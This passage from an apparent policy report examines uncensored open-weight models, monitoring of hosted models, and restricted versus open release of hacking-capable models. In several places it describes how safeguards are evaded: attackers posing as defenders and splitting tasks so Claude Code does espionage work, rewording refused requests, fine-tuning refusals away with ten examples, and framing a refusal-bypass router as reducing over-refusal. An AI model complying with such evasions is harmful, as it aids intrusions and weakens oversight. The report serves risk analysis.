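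The copies are also stored in other people's accounts and on other sites, including the library of Ollama, a popular tool that lets users install a model with one command. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but models from popular producers have far more. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from a producer called huihui-ai, or more than nine per original.

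Suppose a platform deletes 90% of these files at random. If a model exists as an original and two copies, there is a 27% chance that at least one file survives (1 − 0.9^3). With nine copies instead of two, the chance is 65%. The models in highest demand are therefore the hardest to remove.

Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. 10a Labs concludes that action against a few such accounts would reduce availability more than action against producers. It probably would at first, but the work is largely automated, so other accounts could take it over. One of the three converts models of every kind. Uncensored models are a small part of its output of more than 26,000, so closing that account would mostly affect lawful users.

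Another of the three, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The company reports that the account's 936 copies are still available elsewhere as further copies, but does not say how many of them remain or who took the account down. Comparing downloads of the affected models before and after the account disappeared would be a good test of whether removals reduce use.

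### Why the totals differ

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models. Another, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 repositories.

| Study | Method | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Search terms, then sorting by GPT-5 | Originals, copies, mergers and datasets | 12,360 |
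| Lin and colleagues, March 2022 to July 2025 | A program that infers a model's status from its description and its links to other models and datasets | Any text model without proper safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, published October 2025 | Keywords such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay" | Text models whose safeguards someone probably weakened, including copies | 8,608 |

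Lin and colleagues trained a program to distinguish uncensored models from those with safety training, using 1,218 known examples of each. The program, which relied partly on what each model descended from, then labelled the rest of a collection of 17,104 models. It labelled 11,598 as uncensored, of which 8,647 are compressed copies. Excluding the copies leaves 2,951, much closer to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found.

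The two smaller figures still measure different things. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.1. 10a Labs leaves out everything from before 2024 but includes the surge that followed Heretic. Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" probably also picks up models adapted for fiction that still refuse dangerous requests.

Both academic studies tested some of the models. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Lin and colleagues found that 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Modification therefore makes compliance three or four times as likely, but a model with "uncensored"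 in its name may still refuse fairly often.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents each made up 16%. The company classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware.

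It classed all the others as ambiguous. It reported no harmless category, so a program that someone built to search their own files would presumably count as ambiguous too. The 75% therefore should not be read as the share suspected of wrongdoing.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications in a smaller sample. Two security specialists read 229 applications on GitHub and judged 14 (6%) malicious. They classed all 14 as "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and thought most of the others had benign purposes. The two studies sampled different periods and used different criteria for what counts as malicious, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often people misuse uncensored models.

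Many of these applications may have hardly any users. The 1,643 in the later study had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of about seven each. Stars are bookmarks and only a rough measure of interest.

Convenience seems to affect use more than the number of models available. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of Ollama, which appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama's library includes it. If Ollama dropped Dolphin, people could still get it elsewhere, but some developers would probably switch to whatever was easiest to install.

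Some uncensored models also reach the public through hosted services. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on them, including an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned its own uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it. The authorities can act against such businesses more easily than against private users, as they can with apps that create fake nude images. Large intermediaries mostly stay out of this market. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

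Direct evidence of criminal use is limited. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models, some with instructions for building a private hacking assistant. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that people with harmful aims know about the models, but they don't show how many succeed or whether the models made a difference.

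### What downloads and labels leave out

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in total. But ten models account for nearly half of that total, and seven of the ten were released by Mistral or the research group EleutherAI themselves. Most people who downloaded them were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study partly by Hugging Face staff, found that old software inflates the counts by repeatedly fetching models without any real use. They allowed for this by counting at most one download per user per day and, in some analyses, ignoring models more than a year old. Sokhansanj adds that a person who starts a fresh cloud machine usually downloads the model again.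 Counts can also be too low, because any number of people can privately share the file from one download.

Many people use modified models for lawful reasons. Security researchers need a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Other people write erotic fiction or are tired of refusals to harmless questions. Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects that a very small group of companies decides what everyone's AI may say, and argues that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would entrench their power. This is a serious argument about who should set the rules, but it does not reduce the harm done by people who use his program for fraud.

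The labels are also uncertain. 10a Labs labelled models with a single pass by GPT-5, had no people check the results, and did not measure how often it was wrong. Lin and colleagues tested their program on known cases, and about 99% of the models it labelled uncensored were uncensored. Both studies relied on descriptions written by uploaders. If platforms banned models with "uncensored" in the name, uploaders could choose other names, and the counts would fall even if the number of models did not.

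Model size matters more for severe risks. Models with three to eight billion parameters make up 41% of the entries 10a Labs counted. They can write a convincing scam email, but they are far weaker than the models that can attack a company network. The count ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it excludes modified versions of both. One working copy of the strongest open-weight model could add far more to the danger of a major cyberattack than a thousand more uncensored copies of small models would.

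### Synthetic images of child abuse

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for image models, which none of the three counts of uncensored language models covers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and gets it removed, reached the same conclusion. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders because they run privately and without moderation. Offenders also share small add-on files that adapt a general image model for this purpose. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitate the faces of real victims.

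The same analysts saw offenders warn one another against hosted models, and some forums ban members who try to use them. Offenders say they fear the company could trace them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring drives these offenders from hosted services to unmonitored models, so the monitoring may prevent little abuse. It may still stop people who are less careful or less skilled. The IWF also criticises some companies for launching hosted image tools without adequate safeguards.

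Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline had already received more reports of faked images in 2026 than in all of 2025.

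Videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open-source video models became available that year. The timing suggests that these models may have contributed to the increase, but the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports to them.

These figures count only the material that analysts found. The IWF cannot see images on private devices or in encrypted networks, so it believes the true scale is larger. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that one creator may produce a large set of images of the same child, so the number of images is a poor guide to the number of offenders or victims. The figures also do not attribute each image to a particular model, so the conclusion about open-weight tools comes mainly from what analysts see offenders say and share.

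Governments have responded with laws aimed at the modified models. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute a model designed to generate abuse images. It is also giving bodies such as the IWF legal authority to test models for this ability before and after release.

### What platforms and original developers do

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face reviews models mainly after users report them and does not screen uploads for missing safeguards. Of the 11,598 models in their study, 1,916 (16.5%) were labelled "Not-For-All-Audience". They interpret the label to mean that Hugging Face had found a breach of its content policy, but the labelled models had not been removed from the site.

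Models also spread to other platforms that import them from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models, or 33%, on at least one of five other sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. They reported their findings to all six platforms. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services, though WiseModel hosted only one of the models.

Sokhansanj notes that third parties who repost a model on Hugging Face do not have to require a login, so people can also avoid gated downloads by using reposted copies.

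Platforms could search for uncensored models, since researchers with far fewer resources have done so. Hugging Face would then have to decide which ones to remove. Banning every uncensored model would affect security researchers and novelists, while banning only those made for a clearly criminal purpose would leave most of the general-purpose ones online. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if platforms start removing abliterated models.

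It is unclear whether any original developer has asked a platform to take down uncensored versions of its models. 10a Labs traces the models from the original release to finished applications and mentions no such request, but a company could have made one privately.

Some developers would have better grounds for a request than others. According to 10a Labs, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the modified models. Meta could point to the usage policy in its licence, whereas most Qwen licences allow almost any change. Both companies could still report models that break a platform's own rules.

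A developer could promise to search for uncensored copies of each new release and report them to the main platforms. This would take little effort, and outsiders could check it by running the same searches. It could make uncensored copies harder for casual users to find, particularly in the first days after a release, before other accounts have compressed and reposted them. It would not stop a skilled person with Heretic and the original weights from making a new copy.

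## What monitoring of hosted models catches and misses

A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, which it can't do when someone runs an uncensored copy at home. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on users they have caught. These cases are good evidence that monitoring stops some serious misuse, though often after harm has begun. They are much weaker evidence of how much misuse goes unnoticed.

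### From sign-up to ban

Some checks concern who the customer is. The Frontier Model Forum says developers commonly verify users and reserve riskier abilities for customers they have vetted, which is called tiered access. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of trouble, such as someone reselling access or connecting from China, Russia or Iran, where it offers no service. It bans accounts that don't provide that proof.

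A filter on requests or answers may be a small model trained to recognise one kind of forbidden content, or a general language model given written instructions for judging each exchange. It may also be a probe, which checks the main model's internal activity for patterns that indicate such content.

Many harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a friendly message about golf from a "pig butchering" network, a group that befriends strangers online before defrauding them. No filter could reasonably block such a message. Developers therefore also look for patterns across an account, or across many accounts that share payment methods, internet addresses or timing. This review depends on stored records, so investigators have much less to work with on some services that have zero-retention arrangements,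 under which the developer keeps none of the content.

Once investigators confirm misuse, they ban the accounts they can link to the same person or group. They may also warn victims, other developers and the authorities, and use the case to improve the filters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that some of the company's leads come from intelligence partners and public sources rather than its own detection tools.

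### An espionage campaign that monitoring caught late

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

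The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people mainly chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its persistence. It then spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where appropriate. By then the attackers had broken into a handful of the targets and stolen data, and they seem to have given other teams lasting access. The bans stopped the group from using those Claude accounts but could not remove it from networks it had already entered, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as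 the bans.

Anthropic probably prevented some further break-ins, though nobody can say how many. Claude's errors, rather than safeguards, caused some of the attackers' difficulties. It sometimes produced false results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check all its findings. Better models will presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

### A filter that worked, and an operator who came back

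Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, in May 2026, a filter immediately blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of pain. The applicants proposed to work at a military institute on making the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

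The filter blocked every related exchange. Investigators then traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and the authorities.

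The operator returned within days of the ban. It changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described the change as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. The filter had kept Claude from helping with the most dangerous part of the work, but neither the filter nor the ban stopped the project. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

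Google has a wider view of misuse than a company that monitors only its own model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security business, as well as on the use of Google's Gemini models. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

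### Whether banned users move to open-weight models

Many banned users open new accounts. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a ban by one company may interrupt only part of the work.

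There is some evidence that people use hosted and locally run models together. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models on the service's premises. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that this did not affect the finished system. In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Both seem to have used the hosted model for difficult engineering and a local one for work they wanted to keep private.

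Criminals are also interested in open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals soon after its release. The consultant also thought that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was poor.

None of these cases includes evidence of a banned user moving to a particular open-weight model. The share of blocked users who switch is therefore still unknown, and it is one of the most important quantities in the earlier formula.

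The effort that banned users make to return to hosted models is indirect evidence that well under 100% of them switched to open-weight models. Someone who buys fake identities, rents foreign servers and repeatedly replaces closed accounts could avoid all this by downloading a model, so they presumably still found the hosted model worth the effort. Such attempts to return should become less common as open-weight models improve, except among people who want the best model available.

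### Why the number of bans is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of cases caught divided by the total number, including those the developer missed. A developer that banned 900 fraudsters would publish the same number of bans whether it had missed 100 others and caught 90%, or missed 9,100 and caught 9%.

A rise in bans could mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, that the company has changed its rules, that the same people are opening more accounts, or that the company is banning more innocent customers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaking several kinds of rule, and a single organisation can be behind thousands of them.

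Studies of banned accounts have a similar limitation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The figure covers only accounts that were caught, so it doesn't show what share of all malicious hackers use AI this way. Someone who asks for malware may be easier to catch than someone who asks for help understanding a company's network.

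Tips from outsiders show that a company's own systems miss some cases. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report from such tips. A group that investigates Russian influence in Africa alerted it to an operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya. Anthropic chose the nine cases because they were notable, so two in nine is not an estimate of how often its own systems miss cases.

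Companies could make such tips more informative by recording whether their own systems had already flagged each case. If outsiders independently reported 20 operations and the company already knew about 12, its detection rate for operations of that kind would be roughly 60%. This estimate would be too high for groups that hide well from everyone. Planted tests would help with those groups, because the company would know exactly how many cases there were to find. The Frontier Model Forum describes exercises in which one team attacks a system and another defends it, and the attackers could imitate patient criminals over several weeks.

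### How well filters hold up

In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. In one public contest, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. Success rates had been falling slowly, and the figures cover models released up to July 2025, so today's best filters may do better. But The Next Web reported that FAR.AI had jailbroken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that some leading hosted models were still easy to get past in 2026.

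If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, each try has only about a 7% chance (1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067). On a hosted service, each failure also gives the provider a chance to catch the attacker. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the attacker has about a 42% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If three in ten do, the chance falls to 19%.

The benefit of bans shrinks quickly if new accounts are easy to get. With three accounts instead of one, the 42% rises to about 80%. Filters, bans and identity checks therefore depend heavily on one another, and cheap fake or stolen accounts weaken all of them.

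In the cases Anthropic has published, its filters are most reliable on the narrow subjects they were built for. Filters on the stronger models greatly reduced Claude's usefulness to one researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, who could get answers only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among the company's weakest models. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, these models gave what Anthropic considers mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The case also shows that users blocked by a company's newer models can turn to its older, less guarded ones without going to a competitor.

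Safeguards were less reliable when users split up or reworded harmful requests. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was developing malware, but it was less consistent when he divided the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks over later sessions. In a Chinese police case, Claude refused to produce a surveillance report, then named ten private citizens as targets after the user reworded the request. Both the model's refusals and the filters failed in these cases, and reviewing whole accounts seems the best way to catch such failures.

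Some failures are deliberate compromises. Claude's biology filter mainly targets information that could help novices make known weapons, so it largely didn't stop two researchers from using Claude to design new molecules based on venoms and toxins. Similar molecules could become painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably distinguish these purposes. It also concludes that it can safely offer Claude's most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would protect against more misuse than a filter alone, but it would make access harder for a small laboratory without an established reputation.

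#### When customers fine-tune a hosted model

A developer that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the altered model and keep its filters running. Inspecting the data is the weakest of these checks. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests by training it on only ten examples, and one set of ten contained nothing explicitly harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. A reviewer looking for dangerous subjects in the data could easily miss both problems.

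Testing the fine-tuned model is more informative, particularly if the developer compares it with the original. External filters matter even more, because they keep working after fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals. The developer can also withdraw the fine-tuned model later. The developer loses these advantages if it applies its filters only to standard models or doesn't retest a customer's fine-tuned version.

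### Products built on a hosted model

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy after a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, found in tests that the company's talking teddy bear discussed sexual topics and explained how to light matches. The bear ran on one of OpenAI's models. FoloToy took it off sale, then resumed sales later that month after its own safety review.

Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could cut off every FoloToy bear at once, but it did so only after outsiders had bought the toy and talked to it. An explanation of how to light a match is harmless in most settings, so a filter is unlikely to block it without information that the user is a child. FoloToy knew who its customers were and was better placed to prevent the problem. A developer could make such failures less likely by requiring firms to declare when a product is for children and applying stricter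 filters to that product's traffic.

A product can be harmful even when every message is acceptable. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a studio in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to real people and paid to continue. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the payments. To recognise the fraud, Anthropic had to learn how the apps were presented to users.

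Firms that build on hosted models can also give misusers access by accident. Each firm's software identifies itself with an API key, a kind of password, and criminals search public code and phone apps for exposed keys. The attacker's requests appear under the name of an honest customer, who pays for them. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against political parties and media using only stolen keys. Members of a criminal group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. A developer's identity checks help little here, because the account holder is who they claim to be.

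### Use through a military contractor

Some downstream use is authorised but still hard for the developer to see. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven, a targeting system from the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

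The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. He said a human makes the final decision. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unknown whether Claude contributed to the deaths.

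Amodei's answer is still important evidence about monitoring. If the head of the company could not say months later how a customer had used its model in such a serious case, the company's usual checks could hardly have prevented an error there. A military customer has good reasons to keep its operations secret from a supplier, but secrecy moves responsibility for oversight to the contractor and the government, and leaves the developer much less able to act on its public promises.

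Unlike the other cases, this one may have involved no breach to detect. Anthropic banned users in China, Russia and Yemen for developing weapons and targeting software, but it can adjust its usage policy for certain government customers. Filters and account bans only enforce the rules that apply to a customer, so they offer no protection if a permitted use goes wrong. To address that risk, the developer would need to settle before the sale what the customer must test, record and report after an accident.

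### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor that collects enough answers from another company's hosted model can train its own model on them and gain some of the hosted model's abilities without seeing its weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within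 24 hours.

Resellers supplied much of the access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

The activity Anthropic measured later in the year was much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
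| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, and better detection may explain part of the increase, but public exposure in February did not end the practice. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Another company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few tricks that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and kept answers for training.

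A model trained on a hosted model's answers does not inherit its filters, and several of the companies accused of this copying publish their models' weights. Anthropic's own research suggests that such a model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps there too. If so, filters for dangerous topics cannot keep a copy from gaining those abilities. Copying would also shorten the capability lag, which mattered about as much as filter quality in the earlier worked example.

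Strong filters may still protect particular abilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Z.ai gave up. Z.ai then turned to another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. It used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

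#### The Chinese response

China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations as groundless on 9 September and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the accusation against it in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. He argued that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors and protect a monopoly.

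Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and its own use of other people's work is open to criticism. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusation alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors whose books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. But the ministry's defence of distillation does not address the more specific charge of using false identities, using stolen payment cards and evading access limits.

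Other companies have described similar behaviour. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to harvest answers. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities, so the problem is not confined to China. These reports make it likely that large-scale copying took place. But Anthropic has not published most of the internet addresses and account records behind its attributions, and it is much less certain how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying rather than their own research.

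### Holding a model back until the filters improve

Limiting who can use a model seems to prevent copying better than detecting it afterwards does. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had kept from the general public.

In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had extended this caution to future models, pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause applies when a hosted developer has the most control, before resellers and criminals can open accounts. It does not affect models already on sale, and it also makes honest customers wait.

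The promise's value will depend on what Anthropic accepts as an improvement. It could, for example, publish in advance how long outside testers should need to find a universal jailbreak, or what share of planted misuse its monitors should catch. Outsiders could then judge whether the pause ended because of better filters or commercial pressure.

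## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: restricted and open release compared

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected defenders. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do much of the same work. This is the best-documented comparison so far of restricted and open release for models with similar dangerous abilities. But there is only one case of each, and the two models also had very different safeguards.

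| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 17 September | The US government's CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests of GLM-5.3 |
| 30 October | Epoch AI describes its attacks on Firefox |

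Defenders therefore had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's review accounts for the last 14.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing for defensive use. According to Fasano and colleagues, the company expected other models to gain the same ability soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

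The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, an average of at least 70 a day over the 143 days. The count does not measure how many were repaired. Some were probably minor, and attackers might never have discovered others. Still, a total this large very likely includes some that criminals would have used.

No published rule seems to have required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. The version of its safety framework in force since July has no threshold for cyberattacks. Voluntary restraint can reduce risk as much as a commitment can, but outsiders have less reason to expect it with later models.

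### What Z.ai's review covered

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and KrASIA reports that verified users could also apply to use the most sensitive functions under a "trusted access" programme. Ordinary customers could already use the model through Z.ai's paid service, so this was a staged release in which only the weights were delayed.

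Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in simulated environments. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in turning flaws into attacks.

Little is known about the review beyond its length, its purpose and the involvement of vetted partners. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Zhipu's description of a comprehensive two-week safety evaluation, which the model card does not mention. It is not known whether anyone fine-tuned the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or what result would have stopped the release.

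Z.ai gave more detail about earlier work with outside experts. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used the model to search real software and verified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. This work is good evidence of what the model can do for defenders, but it did not test how easily a criminal could get past the model's safeguards.

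According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while GLM-5.3's weights were still on hold. Flash has 320 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. It is unclear whether Z.ai reviewed Flash in the same way as GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's later tests suggest that it should have.

Z.ai published the full GLM-5.3 model with one unusual licence term, which requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a hosted service. This is slightly stricter than GLM-5.2's MIT licence, but smaller organisations can still host the model, fine-tune it and sell products built on it without a review. Organisations of any size can also run it privately without one.

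### How capable GLM-5.3 turned out to be

Z.ai's own scores showed a large improvement over its previous model, and most outside tests confirmed it. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its assessment of 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

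In October, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

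| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, ExploitBench | 54.4% | GLM-5.2 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% |
| Z.ai, ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 of 869 tasks | GLM-5.2 39, Kimi K3 70, GPT-5.6 Sol 293 |
| Anthropic, working exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview 56 |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Best openly available model, but behind the leaders |
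| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Attack-code ability more than doubled | Z.ai's previous model |

According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 solved almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3, previously the strongest open-weight model. The marginal risk of its release is therefore substantial compared with other open models, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model, solved more than twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3.

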